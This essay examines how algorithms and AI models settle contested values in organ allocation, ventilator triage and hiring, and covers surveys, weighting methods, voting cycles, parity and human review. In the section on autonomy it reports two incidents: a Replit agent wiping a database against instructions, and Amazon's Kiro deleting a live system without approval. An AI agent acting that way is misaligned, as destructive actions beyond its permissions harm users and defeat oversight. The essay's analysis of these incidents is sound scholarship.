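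Even one person may not have a settled view of which metric matters. Participants in *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) first described fairness in terms of individual qualifications. When the researchers asked them what they would need to know to judge a shortlist, many wanted to compare the mix of groups on it with the mix in the pool of job seekers.

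### Should experts or the public choose?

Doctors and ethicists, the obvious candidates to choose the values for a triage system, disagree about how much each consequence of a rule matters. They know what usually happens to patients under different rules, and they are more likely than most people to notice when a rule contradicts itself, but this knowledge doesn't tell them how to weigh the consequences. When patients would benefit equally from a ventilator, Australian government guidance favoured vulnerable groups, people with dependants and frontline medical workers. An American expert panel suggested favouring children or pregnant women, and New York's Task Force chose a lottery with priority for children.

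*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which kidney specialists preferred to leave the social side of allocation to policymakers. Still, a hospital in an emergency needs one workable rule, and a professional body can draft it faster and more coherently than a referendum could. This is a good reason to let experts write the first version, but it doesn't give them a special claim to the final say on what matters.

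The alternative is to ask the public. For *Which features of patients are morally relevant in ventilator triage?* (2022), Chan, Schaich Borg and colleagues ran two surveys in Britain during the pandemic and compared the answers with guidance from the British Medical Association (BMA). In the first, 525 people listed features that doctors should and should not consider. In the second, 505 people rated 30 features from −3 (counts strongly against getting the ventilator) to +3 (counts strongly in favour).

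| Feature of the patient | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Will die very soon without a ventilator | +2.02 |
| Is pregnant | +1.98 |
| Has waited a long time | +1.66 |
| Would live a long time after treatment | +1.30 |
| Has several dependants | +1.06 |
| Is older than the other patient | +0.47 |
| Has a low chance of survival even with a ventilator | −0.21 |
| Has committed a violent crime | −0.65 |

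The public agreed with the BMA that race and gender shouldn't count, but parts of its guidance had less support. Nearly every triage protocol counts a low chance of survival against a patient, but only 51 per cent of respondents thought it should, and 28 per cent thought it should count in the patient's favour. These respondents may have seen such patients as worse off and therefore more deserving of help. The BMA would have prioritised health workers who did not treat COVID patients, but fewer than half of respondents favoured this.

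The answers also depended on how the researchers asked. In the first survey, 81 per cent named age as something doctors should consider, often as a sign of life expectancy or the prospect of recovery. In the second, only 21 per cent thought being older should count against a patient, and the average rating slightly favoured the older patient. The first survey's instructions had used age as an example, which probably brought it to mind. A program built on that survey alone might have penalised older patients more than the public wanted.

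The main objection to following such surveys is that a popular view can be unjust. One in five respondents would have counted a disability against a patient. Chan and colleagues think public opinion matters to policymakers who want to respect the community's values, but they do not treat it as a moral authority. A government could forbid some criteria, such as race and disability, and consult the public on the rest.

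A practical problem would remain even then, because a program that scores patients needs a weight for each factor, and the ratings don't provide one. Pregnancy has a higher average rating than long life expectancy, but this doesn't show how many extra years of life would outweigh a pregnancy.

### Learning weights from people's choices

One way to find weights is to infer them from people's choices, as OPTN did for parts of the lung score. Rachel Freedman and colleagues did this in 2020 for kidney exchanges, in which patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors with other patients. They used a statistical model called Bradley–Terry, which gives each type of patient a strength, s, and predicts how often people will choose one over another:

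chance that people choose A over B = s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B))

If A has a strength of 3 and B has a strength of 1, about 75 per cent of people should choose A. Freedman and colleagues used the estimated strengths in a simulated exchange, but only to break ties between sets of swaps that produced the same number of transplants. This limited the harm a bad estimate could do, because public preferences never reduced the number of people who got a kidney.

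The method assumes that people have stable preferences and that the model can represent them. Keswani and colleagues tested both assumptions by interviewing 20 Americans, who imagined helping a hospital committee write rules for allocating kidneys. Each participant chose between the two patients in each of three pairs and explained the choices aloud.

Most participants said they gave some features more weight than others, much as the scoring formula for donor lungs does. But few could supply exact weights, and half of them treated at least some features in ways a weighted sum can't capture. For example, one participant gave priority to patients with dependants but made no distinction between one child and two, because losing a parent would be terrible in either case. A formula that adds points for each dependant has to give a second child as much weight as the first. A programmer could fix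 this by recording only whether a patient has dependants, but that would misrepresent people who think the number matters. Others cared about dependants only if they were young, so the weight of one fact depended on another.

Four of the 20 participants changed their minds about which features mattered, and six were unsure of some of their decisions. One had said that a patient's ability to work after the transplant was irrelevant, then used it in a later comparison as a sign of quality of life. Keswani and colleagues see such changes as part of learning. If they are right, a system trained on people's first answers may learn views that those people would abandon with more thought, and developers should let them deliberate before recording their choices.

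The interviews don't show how common the problem is. The sample was small, and Keswani and colleagues showed everyone two comparisons from earlier research by Boerstler and colleagues, in which many people had changed their answers when asked the same question again. People would probably answer easier cases more consistently. A weighted sum can also predict people's choices fairly well even if they don't reason that way.

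However, people would still disagree even if prediction improved. In the two shared comparisons, participants split 14 to 6 and 12 to 8. A system that always follows the majority would give the kidney to the same patient every time, and the minority's values would never affect the result.

### What if the majority contradicts itself?

Sometimes there isn't even a consistent majority to follow. Suppose that three patients need one kidney, and three voters have to rank them.

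| Patient | Years waiting | Years of life gained | Dependants |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 8 | 10 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 20 | 0 |
| F | 2 | 15 | 3 |

The first voter goes by waiting time and ranks them D, E, F. The second goes by years gained and ranks them E, F, D. The third goes by dependants and ranks them F, D, E.

Each voter's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle. The first and third voters prefer D to E, the first and second prefer E to F, and the second and third prefer F to D. Whoever gets the kidney, two of the three voters would have preferred to give it to the same other person.

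If the committee votes on two patients at a time and drops the loser, the order of the votes decides the outcome. F wins if the first vote is between D and E, D wins if it is between E and F, and E wins if it is between F and D. The person who sets the agenda can therefore choose the patient without casting a vote. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century.

A points system avoids the cycle but produces a tie. If each voter gives two points to their favourite and one to their second choice, all three patients get three points. To break the tie, the committee would need to know how strongly each voter feels and how to compare one voter's feelings with another's. Cycles may be uncommon when most people share the same priorities, but software that combines people's choices can hide a cycle by always returning a ranking.

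### Can a fair procedure replace agreement?

The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin argued that people who disagree about the right allocation may still accept a decision if it is reached through a fair process. They developed the idea for health insurers, which must decide which treatments to cover, and set four conditions. The organisation must publish its decisions and its reasons (publicity). The reasons must be ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant (relevance). People must be able to challenge decisions, and the organisation must revise them in the light of new evidence (revision and appeals). Someone must make sure that the organisation meets these three conditions (enforcement).

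The donor lung score does fairly well on publicity, since anyone can look up the weights and comment on proposed changes. A company that has a language model choose applicants without giving it any weights does badly, because the company doesn't know what weights the model uses and so can't publish them. The relevance condition would also rule out deciding by surname or résumé formatting.

But the condition doesn't rule out enough to produce a decision. Fair-minded people could accept waiting time, years gained and dependants as relevant to who gets a kidney, and the three voters would still be deadlocked. The result may then depend on who has the final vote. That happened in 2025 if OPTN's lung committee really opposed the weights that the board adopted. Both bodies were part of the official procedure.

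Daniels and Sabin's defenders can answer that the conditions are meant to make a decision legitimate, not to prove it correct. A patient who loses under a published rule can at least see why and campaign to change it. This answer is stronger if people can object before the rule takes effect, because by the time someone can appeal against a score, the developer has usually chosen which facts the software will record. In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2019) propose ways for affected people to dissent during a system's design and training as well as after its release.

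### Why not draw lots?

A lottery gives each person an equal chance, so nobody has to rank their claims. It is also quick, and applicants can't improve their odds with better writing software. But it ignores how much each person would benefit. In the earlier example of three ventilator patients, ten more people died in every 100 cases as a result.

As a compromise, a weighted lottery gives patients who would benefit more a better chance of winning, but it may save few additional lives. Suppose three patients with survival chances of 70, 60 and 50 per cent need the same ventilator. If their chances of winning are proportional to their chances of survival, the lottery saves about 61 lives in 100 such cases, compared with 60 if their chances of winning are equal. The difference is small because their survival chances are similar. Favouring the likeliest survivors more strongly would save more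 lives, but someone would have to decide how strongly, which brings back the original dispute.

A lottery is easier to justify when the candidates' claims are nearly equal or the scores are too rough to separate them. Officials still have to decide who enters the draw, as New York's Task Force did when it divided patients into colour bands. In hiring, lotteries near the cut-off can also help when several employers use the same screener. Every employer would reject an applicant who always scores one point too low, but separate lotteries would probably get her at least one interview.

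### Hard choices

The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks drawing lots is the wrong response to some of these cases. In *Human in the Loop!*, she defines a hard choice as one between options that can be compared, although neither is better and they are not equally good. She calls such options "on a par". Typically, each is better in some respects, and they are similar in overall value.

The small-improvement argument, made earlier about two health budgets, also applies to job applicants. Suppose a laboratory has two finalists. Maya is more original and Tom is more reliable, and after reading everything the committee finds neither better overall. Maya then publishes one more minor paper. She is now a slightly better candidate, but the committee still doesn't think she is better than Tom. If the two had been exactly equal, even a small improvement would have put her ahead. So they were not equal,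 even though neither was better.

*Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (Goodman, 2021) explains why this is a problem for software. A machine learning system pursues an objective function, which gives every outcome a single number, and any two numbers are either equal or one is higher. If the system gives both finalists 80 points and adds one for the new paper, Maya wins with 81. If it gives Tom 81.5 to prevent this, it ranks him above Maya even before she publishes the paper. No set of scores can match the committee's judgement. Goodman thinks that some definitions of fairness are also on a par, so people have to commit to one before a system can apply it.

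Chang argues that people can make a hard choice by committing to a feature of one option, which creates a new reason to choose it. The laboratory might commit itself to original research and choose Maya for that reason. According to Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, Chang accepted in a talk that a machine could predict such a commitment but denied that it could make one on people's behalf.

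She therefore proposes that machines recognise hard choices and hand them to people. According to Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model*, her team is developing a system that would flag such choices to a hiring committee. The committee would say what it values most, and its answer would shape both that decision and later ones. The project was planned to last one year and uses simplified "toy" models, so it is still far from a working résumé screener.

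A system needs more than the option to declare a tie to detect a hard choice. Castleman and colleagues rewarded screeners for abstaining between equally qualified candidates, but one extra qualification should break a tie between equals. A developer could test a system that abstains between Maya and Tom by adding one more minor paper to Maya's résumé. If the system then picks Maya, it was treating them as equal. If it still abstains, it may be treating them as on a par, or it may have missed the paper.

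Sceptics can reply that the committee doesn't know which finalist is better, and that someone with more information or better judgement would. Chang answers with a choice between apple pie and lemon sorbet. A person who has tasted both knows how much she likes each, but she may still find neither tastier, and adding whipped cream to the pie may not change that. The example is fairly convincing for desserts because she is the authority on her own taste, but nobody has the same authority over who deserves a kidney. It shows that parity is possible, but a triage committee that can't decide may still be overlooking a correct answer.

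Another reply is that the options are equal after all, and people are bad at noticing small improvements. A minor paper might put Maya ahead by a margin too small for the committee to detect. This can explain some cases, but it becomes less plausible as the improvement grows. If the committee still doesn't judge Maya the better candidate after she adds two minor papers or a small prize, it would have to be missing differences that it notices easily when it compares Maya with and without them.

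What a hospital or employer should do depends on which explanation is right. If a ranking exists but nobody knows it, they should gather more evidence, and may toss a coin when time runs out. If the options are equal, they may toss a coin straight away. If the options are on a par, Chang holds that nothing about the options themselves makes a coin toss acceptable, though outside reasons such as saving time could. A triage officer with two dying patients has two such reasons, the need to act quickly and the need to avoid favouritism. A hiring committee with a week to spare cannot appeal to urgency.

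Handing hard choices to people is also risky, because a committee that decides what it values after meeting Maya and Tom can pick whichever quality favours the person it already liked. Chang's design offers some protection if the committee has to record its commitment and apply it to the next pair of finalists. It offers less protection to people who are not on the committee but are bound by its decisions. Someone who chooses between two careers commits only herself, whereas a hospital committee that commits to saving parents first also binds patients without children, who may never have had a say.

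## In what sense does delegation make a system autonomous?

An employer who lets a program pick the finalists may not notice that there was a choice to make, unlike a hospital committee that decides to give parents priority for ventilators. People often call such a program autonomous, but engineers and philosophers mean different things by the word.

Operational autonomy is a system's capacity to produce or carry out a decision without a human acting at that moment. Discretion is room to choose among several outcomes that the instructions permit. Moral autonomy is the capacity to set one's own principles and answer for them. Medsker and Virmani argue in *The accountability vacuum* (2026) that it is a category mistake to confuse the engineer's sense of autonomy, working without a prompt at each step, with Kant's idea of a rational being that gives itself the moral law. They think no current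 AI system has autonomy in Kant's sense.

A system can have one of these without the others. A filter that automatically rejects unlicensed nurses has operational autonomy but no discretion, because it is instructed to check only for a license. A language model that recommends one of two finalists may have a lot of discretion, although nothing happens until a recruiter acts on its recommendation.

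Acting unsupervised is also different from using discretion. Medsker and Virmani describe a 2025 incident involving an agent (a program that carries out a series of actions towards a goal) made by the software company Replit. The agent wiped a database after its user had told it not to touch live data. Its access permissions made this possible, but its instructions forbade it, so the agent was disobeying rather than using discretion.

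The autonomy of the patient or applicant is a separate matter. Either a committee or a program can make a decision that respects or damages a person's ability to direct her own life.

### From delegation to discretion

The argument that delegation can give software discretion has four premises:

1. The decision requires a ranking of contested values.
2. The instructions do not fix that ranking.
3. The system returns one outcome.
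4. That outcome takes effect.

Suppose a laboratory is choosing between Maya, who is more original, and Tom, who is more reliable. It tells a language model to pick the better candidate and hires whomever the model names. The instruction permits either answer, so the model exercises discretion when it names Maya.

The first premise is false for many decisions. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) studies the people and programs that judge which of two chatbot answers is better, so that developers can train models on their judgements. It compares each pair of answers against a list of principles. In a consensus case, at least one principle favours one answer and none favours the other. In a conflict case, two principles favour different answers, and in a case of indifference, no principle favours either. Only conflict and indifference leave room for discretion.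 If Tom had one more relevant skill than Maya and matched her in every other respect, the laboratory would have a consensus case.

Buyl and colleagues used GPT-4o to apply 21 principles to pairs of chatbot answers from two datasets, and found that the principles conflicted in only 15 to 20 per cent of the pairs. Adding principles tends to create more conflicts. Conflict is also probably more common among applicants near a cut-off, who often have similar scores for different reasons.

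A system that picks the worse candidate in a consensus case is making a mistake. Buyl and colleagues call such judgements arbitrary discretion, but *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) treats them as misreading or ignoring the principles. The latter description fits hiring better, because no employer's values could have justified Llama 3.1 8B's choice of a candidate who lacked a required skill over one who had it.

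Whether the second premise holds depends on what counts as an instruction. If the numbers inside a trained model count, they leave nothing open, because they determine its output apart from any deliberate randomness. But the employer did not write those numbers and could not read a hiring policy from them. A clerk's brain may likewise determine what she does with a vague order, and people still say that the order left her discretion. Discretion is therefore relative to the instructions someone gave, and ranges from very little under a published points table to a great deal under "pick the best".

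The third premise fails if the system abstains or returns several options. The fourth fails if someone considers the case afresh before anything happens, but a recruiter who sees only the top 20 names does not do this for every applicant.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. If the laboratory tossed a coin, the coin would also return one permitted outcome that took effect, but nobody would say it had discretion. Unlike coin tosses, a model's choices follow a pattern, as when GPT-4o gave the kidney to a young patient over a parent every time. Over thousands of cases, such a pattern has the same effect as a written policy.

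The argument therefore needs a fifth premise, that the outcome depends systematically on the candidates' features. With this premise, the argument shows that a system can decide what its instructions leave open, but not that the system has moral autonomy, because none of the premises requires the system to understand the values, endorse a principle or answer for its choice.

### A liver policy with its values set beforehand

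Software can also produce a contested ranking without any discretion. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, gives the example of American policies for allocating donor livers, which Bertsimas, Papalexopoulos and colleagues (2019), in *Balancing Efficiency and Fairness in Liver Distribution*, simulated with patient and donor records from 2010 and 2011. They compared seven kinds of policy. One of these offers a liver first to nearby patients in the most urgent categories and then ranks everyone else in the country by a single formula:

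score = MELD − λ × distance

MELD (Model for End-Stage Liver Disease) measures how urgently a patient needs a transplant, distance is measured from the donor's hospital to the patient's, and λ sets the weight given to distance.

Suppose one patient has a MELD score of 34 and is 400 nautical miles away, while another has a score of 28 and is 50 miles away. If λ is 0.01, the first patient gets 34 − 4 = 30 points and the second gets 28 − 0.5 = 27.5, so the sicker patient has priority. If λ is 0.02, the scores are 26 and 27, so the closer patient has priority. One point of urgency offsets 100 miles of distance at the lower λ, but only 50 at the higher.

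Once policymakers have set λ, the program only does arithmetic. Wang says the rule already resolves each individual allocation, and describes the choice among rules as a second-order question. Simulations can help with that question by showing how each policy affects deaths, travel and differences in access between regions. They can rule out any policy that another beats on at least one measure and matches on the rest. Among the remaining policies, an improvement on one measure means a loss on another, and Bertsimas and colleagues left the choice among them to policymakers.

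In February 2020, the OPTN introduced a liver allocation policy that combines bands of urgency with circles of fixed size around the donor's hospital. According to *US Population Size and Outcomes of Adults on Liver Transplant Waiting Lists*, critics objected that it ignored population density. A circle with a radius of 150 nautical miles takes in the whole mid-Atlantic region if centred on Philadelphia, but mostly thinly populated land if centred on Salt Lake City. Bertsimas and colleagues had simulated an alternative whose circles grow until they include enough patients. How much population should count was therefore decided by the people who wrote the rule, not by the software that applies it.

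### Five ways to delegate the same decision

The liver formula is an example of the first arrangement in the table. Each later arrangement leaves more for the system to decide or carry out.

| Arrangement | Who settled the value question? | Did anyone know? | What remains for the system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed points table | The people who set the points | Yes, though they may have missed some effects | Arithmetic |
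| Fixed table fed by predicted survival | The people who chose the formula and the time horizon | Mostly, though effects on some groups may appear later | Predicting survival |
| Weights learned from past decisions | Earlier decision-makers and the developers who chose the examples, without agreeing on a rule | Often not | Applying a ranking that nobody wrote down |
| Language model told to pick the best candidate | Nobody beforehand, although training and the wording of the instruction shape the answer | Usually not, unless someone tests the model | Supplying a meaning for "best" |
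| Agent that also sends the rejection | Whoever or whatever settled the ranking | As for the method that produced the ranking | Carrying out the decision, and perhaps choosing how |

Britain allocates livers from donors declared brain-dead using a fixed formula whose inputs are predictions. NHSBT, the public body responsible for organ donation and transplantation, defines a patient's Transplant Benefit Score as estimated survival over five years with a particular donor's liver, minus estimated survival over the same period on the waiting list. *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* reports that the calculation uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor.

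The aim of the formula matters as much as its accuracy. Here are three invented patients, with their expected days of survival over the next five years:

| Patient | Without a transplant | With a transplant | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | 900 | 1,700 | 800 |
| H | 200 | 900 | 700 |
| K | 400 | 1,500 | 1,100 |

Under a policy based on need, the liver would go to H, who would die soonest without it. Under one based on survival after the operation it would go to G, and under one based on benefit it would go to K. British planners compared these three aims in a simulation, according to *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate*. The benefit model reduced deaths on the waiting list and produced the most life-years. It has been in use since March 2018.

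The main value choice was therefore deliberate, but a formula can have effects that are hard to see from its definition. The British score tends to rank older patients above younger ones with equally severe liver disease, because it predicts that the older patients would die much sooner without a transplant. It also counts only five years of survival, so the decades a younger patient might live beyond that don't raise her score. The model that predicts survival can't change this limit, which is part of the formula.

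Training a model on past decisions may settle the trade-offs without anyone stating them. Amazon's experimental screener, for example, learned to penalise the word "women's" without anyone deciding that it should. After training, such a model can be as mechanical as a points table, giving the same résumé the same score every time. But unlike a points table, it has no set of weights that someone wrote down, defended and could be asked to change.

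A language model told to pick the best candidate receives even less guidance, so it has a great deal of discretion. An employer can reduce that discretion by specifying how much each criterion counts, but would then have to check that the model follows the specification.

Letting an agent send the rejection adds operational autonomy but not necessarily discretion, since a points table connected to an email program could send it too. The agent gains discretion if it can also choose the means. According to Medsker and Virmani, in December 2025 Amazon's coding agent Kiro was assigned to fix a fault in a billing service and deleted and rebuilt the live system without asking for approval, causing a 13-hour outage. A hiring agent told to fill a job by Friday might likewise stop reading applications once it had enough good applicants. This would favour people who applied early, although nobody had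 chosen to allocate interviews first come, first served.

### Does software only carry out its designers' choices?

The strongest objection to attributing discretion to software is that people made all the choices that matter. Medsker and Virmani argue that whatever looks like a system's decision results from goals, limits and permitted actions that humans chose. In the Kiro case, people designed the training, set the permissions and authorised the agent's use. Calling the outcome the machine's decision draws attention away from those people.

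This is right about the liver formula. If the policymakers set λ to 0.02 and a sicker patient waits because she is 400 miles away, the software has done what they chose. It is less convincing for learned weights and open instructions, which can settle questions that no designer considered. For instance, the model tested at Malt penalized freelancers for charging low rates, although nobody had told it to.

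Developers may also fail to pass on the choices they do want a model to follow. Buyl and colleagues trained a scoring model on people's judgements of chatbot answers. Its scores went against the principles in 21.8 per cent of consensus cases, compared with 28.9 per cent for the people's own judgements. The researchers then used scores from such models to train Llama 3 8B, a small language model. It went against the consensus 66.1 per cent of the time before this training and 67.3 per cent afterwards, so the training transferred almost nothing.

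That result has some weaknesses as evidence. Choosing at random would have gone against the consensus about half the time, so the model may have been bad at comparing answers. The training was meant to change the answers the model wrote, but the test had it choose between answers written by others. GPT-4o also defined the consensus, so some of the apparent errors may be GPT-4o's own. Still, the experiment shows that a model's behaviour can differ greatly from what its developer intended.

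Even the code for a fixed formula may differ from the rule its designers approved. NHSBT's *Ninety Month Review* reports that in September 2019, when new kidney and pancreas schemes came in, an "unexpected and untested change" entered the liver scheme. The change affected how many patients appeared on the list when the system matched a liver. This was an error rather than an exercise of discretion, since the rule did not permit it, but it meant that the software was not carrying out its designers' choice.

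A defender of the objection can answer that failing to specify something is a human choice. The manager who told a model to pick the best candidate could have said what she meant by "best", or tested which qualities raised a candidate's ranking. If she did neither, she chose to accept whatever ranking the model produced.

This is a good reason to hold her responsible, but leaving a question open is different from answering it. A parliament that bans unreasonable noise lets judges interpret the word "unreasonable". It has not decided whether a neighbour may practise the trumpet at ten in the evening. Likewise, the manager has chosen to delegate, but the ranking comes from the model. Buyl and colleagues draw a similar parallel with judges, but note that courts develop precedents gradually and can correct them through review. A model can repeat the same questionable judgement across millions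 of interactions as soon as developers release it.

Another difference is that the liver formula depends on what its principals think about the trade-off, while the model's ranking may not. If policymakers decided that travel mattered less, they would lower λ and the ranking of liver patients would change. If a client at Malt decided that cheap freelancers were a bargain, the model's scores would stay the same until someone noticed the mismatch and rewrote the instruction.

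### When a delegate merely carries out its principal's will

Loi and Spielkamp (2021), in *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, describe an ideal form of delegation in which the person stays in control. It has three main conditions:

- Every task that she hands over contributes to her goal in the way she intended.
- She sets the overall goal and the most important limits, and has a reasonable guarantee that the system merely implements her will.
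- She fully understands her relation to the system, including how relying on it may change her own beliefs and perhaps her values.

Loi and Spielkamp argue that under these conditions she remains fully responsible for the system's actions as well as her own. They add that real delegation rarely meets these conditions.

They imagine a human resources employee who uses software to rate applicants' CVs. Her training was poor, so she doesn't know that the software is unsuitable for some jobs. Her managers encourage her to use it for every job and leave her little time to read applications herself. She has formally delegated the rating, but the managers' decisions about training and deadlines explain much of what happens, so responsibility is spread across the organisation.

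Delegation can also fail because someone else has set the system's goal. In Loi and Spielkamp's example, a woman joins a social network because all her friends use it. She wants company, but the designers built it to maximise the time she spends looking at the screen. She accepts that goal only because the alternatives are worse. Other people accept a system because they don't understand it, and would stop using it if they did.

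A delegation can produce good results without being ideal. Loi and Spielkamp imagine a company whose chief executive has sounder principles than the government that buys its software. The software follows her principles instead of the ones the government asked for, and the public is better off. But the government doesn't know how the software reaches its decisions, so under the second and third conditions, the government is no longer just carrying out its own policy through a machine.

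A system can implement a person's will only if she has one, and in value-laden allocation she may not have formed one. The policymakers who set λ had to decide how much a mile should count, but someone who asks for the best candidate may never have considered whether originality matters more than reliability. Few of the people Keswani and colleagues interviewed about kidney allocation could give exact weights. In such cases even a perfectly obedient system would have to go beyond what its principal had decided. She could come closer to ideal delegation by judging a few difficult pairs of candidates herself and writing down her reasons before seeing the system's answers.

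### Could a system have moral autonomy?

Philosophers disagree about whether software could ever set its own principles and answer for them. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) divides their views into accommodating and sceptical ones. On accommodating views, a sufficiently complex system could in principle have the necessary capacities, such as rationality and normative judgement. On sceptical views, current systems lack something essential, such as consciousness, moral understanding or the ability to act for reasons.

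*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) defends the sceptical side, arguing that moral responsibility requires an agent that can make commitments. Such an agent must have thoughts that mean something to it and be able to regard its actions as its own. A thermometer reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and Keshet thinks a language model's output also gets its meaning from people's interpretation.

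He also rejects the idea that varied answers show that a model is choosing. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software around it usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. If a model gives "Maya" a probability of 60 per cent and "Tom" 40 per cent, it will name Maya about 60 times in a hundred runs. If the operator sets the software to always take the most likely answer, it will name Maya every time. The output is not a commitment to originality under either setting.

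This part of Keshet's argument is strong, but his account of training is incomplete. He says that models learn to predict human text and that sampling begins only when they are in use. Buyl and colleagues explain that developers often train a model further by scoring answers sampled from it. Its output can therefore reflect goals such as safety as well as patterns in language. A sceptic can reply that these are the developers' goals, and that rewarding a model for pursuing them doesn't make them its own. Much then depends on whether thoughts must have meaning for the thinker in a way that no functional test could detect, which accommodating philosophers deny.

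Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, call today's AI agents autonomous only in the sense that the agents can select actions, adjust plans and pursue goals without continuous guidance. They argue from John Rawls's political philosophy that AI systems could in principle become persons, which for Rawls requires a capacity for a sense of justice and a capacity for a conception of the good, roughly an idea of what makes life worthwhile. They argue that neither capacity requires sentience, the ability to have experiences that feel good or bad. But they don't think current systems have these two capacities, or that future ones will acquire them without deliberate design.

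On their reading of Rawls, a sense of justice involves acting from fair principles and not just in accordance with them. A citizen who obeys the rules only when it suits him lacks it. They think the important question for a system is whether its commitment would hold across a wide range of circumstances. They suggest testing whether it applies the same principle when it is in the majority and in the minority, and whether its answers stay consistent when the input varies.

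Claude 3.5 Haiku failed a test of this kind in the kidney experiments, where some of its choices changed with the order of the patients. It is an older model, and people are sometimes inconsistent too. But unlike the model in that experiment, a person can later notice the contradiction, decide which answer she stands by and explain why to the patient who was not chosen.

Stability also matters because, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes, models can produce answers from incompatible moral perspectives instead of having one standpoint of their own. In Zohny's ventilator debate, for example, a single model played both the consequentialist and the virtue ethicist and cast opposing votes for them. This resembles an actor's skill more than a moral position, although actors also have views of their own.

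For Wang, the missing capacity is the ability to revise one's own objectives. People facing a hard choice can reconsider what they care about and come to prefer one option. Wang argues that no known technology lets an AI agent revise its objectives in a comparable way. Some experimental systems can modify the function that scores their own behaviour, but only within a framework that people designed for their own purposes. Wang presents this as expert opinion, not as something he has proved. He also doubts that building a more autonomous agent would be wise, since it might adopt goals that conflict with ours. People might also want to make some trade-offs themselves, even if a machine could.

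*Black Box Deployed* (2025) sets aside moral agency and asks how a system must behave before people can responsibly use it. It proposes judging moral competence by behaviour, including whether a system's answers match moral expectations, whether it gives a usable justification and whether people can correct it. This is practical, since a hospital can't wait for philosophers to agree about consciousness. But the test of matching moral expectations works best where people share them. If half of a hospital's patients think parents should come first and the other half disagree, no system can match both expectations, and the hospital has to choose between them before it can apply this test.

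## Does a human reviewer keep the decision in human hands?

Organisations that don't want software to make value judgements alone usually have it score or rank the candidates, then have a recruiter or doctor decide what to do with the result. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, cite a 2024 survey in which only 21 per cent of companies rejected applicants without human review. Participants in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) strongly preferred hiring systems in which a person decides after the AI.

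A person can hold the formal power to decide without ever using it, like a manager who approves 200 rejections with one click. To be the real decider, a reviewer needs at least four things:

- time to read the case and form her own view
- information that the score lacks, such as a doctor's knowledge that sedatives explain a patient's poor brain rating
- authority to depart from the recommendation, without more trouble than she would have for agreeing with it
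- sight of the people whom the software screened out

*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of recruitment software, treats human review as weak evidence of human control if the reviewer lacks time, authority or information.

New York's ventilator protocol gives its triage committee little discretion, partly to protect patients from favouritism. The committee never meets the patients and has to draw lots to choose between two adults in the red band.

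### The 980 applicants nobody sees

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and 100 of them would do it well. An AI screener ranks everyone and shows the recruiter the top 20, who include 15 of those 100. With unlimited time and perfect judgment, the recruiter can reject the five weak candidates and interview the best of the rest. But she can't interview any of the 85 good candidates the screener left off her list.

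She can't correct a bias in the ranking either. If 50 of the 100 good candidates are women, and the screener marks down career breaks, perhaps only three of the 15 good candidates on her list are women. Even if she interviewed all three, the other 47 would still be excluded.

She may see nothing wrong with the list. By reading it, she can tell that 75 per cent of the people on it are suitable, but she can't estimate what share of all suitable applicants reached it. That share, the screener's recall, is only 15 per cent. In a simulation with 1,000 pairs of résumés and jobs, *Quantifying Algorithmic Friction in Automated Resume Screening Systems* (2026) found that a keyword filter had a recall of 45 per cent, so the other 55 per cent of qualified candidates dropped out before any human review. A program that compared meanings instead of exact words had a recall of 92 per cent.

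A reviewer could read every application, but it would take a long time. *Hiring as Exploration* cites a study in which recruiters for software engineering jobs spent a median of 31 seconds on each résumé. At that speed, the list of 20 takes about ten minutes and all 1,000 applications take more than eight and a half hours. A faster option is to read a random 50 of the 980 rejected applications, which takes about 26 minutes. The sample would include about four good candidates on average, with only about a 1 per cent chance of including none. The employer would find very few of the good candidates this way, but would learn that the screener was missing many.

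### How closely do people follow a biased recommendation?

Even for the candidates she does see, a reviewer may not judge independently. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when there is reason not to. Wilson and colleagues tested how much racial bias people pick up from hiring software. Their 528 participants were Americans from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, so most were not professional recruiters.

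Each participant screened résumés for four jobs, with four minutes per job to choose three of five male candidates for an interview. Two of the candidates were White, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. Other people had rated these four candidates' work histories as similarly good. The researchers signalled race through names and memberships, such as a Black student association. They included a fifth, unqualified candidate to disguise the purpose of the study and catch careless participants.

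Participants had no AI recommendations in the first round. In the other three, they saw simulated recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or completely biased. The researchers set the moderate bias by copying or reversing the rates at which three real language models had favoured White candidates. The table shows the results for high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner and construction manager.

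| Recommendations | Share that favoured White candidates (%) | Chance that the participant chose mostly White candidates (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3 |
| Neutral | 50.0 | 48.8 |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 73.7 | 75.0 |
| Complete bias towards White candidates | 100.0 | 90.4 |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | 26.3 | 25.0 |
| Complete bias against White candidates | 0.0 | 9.3 |

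Participants matched the moderately biased software almost exactly and resisted the completely biased software only slightly. Everyone had to choose three people, so "mostly White" here means two White candidates and one other. The results therefore imply that, under complete bias towards White candidates, participants selected about 95 per cent of the White candidates and 55 per cent of the others, an impact ratio of 0.58. Under moderate bias, the ratio is 0.71, still below the four-fifths benchmark. Without AI, participants selected about 75 per cent of both groups.

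Because the four candidates were about equally good, a participant who followed the software made no obvious mistake in any single case. The harm is visible only across many decisions, which an individual reviewer rarely examines together. People may be especially easy to steer in close cases like these.

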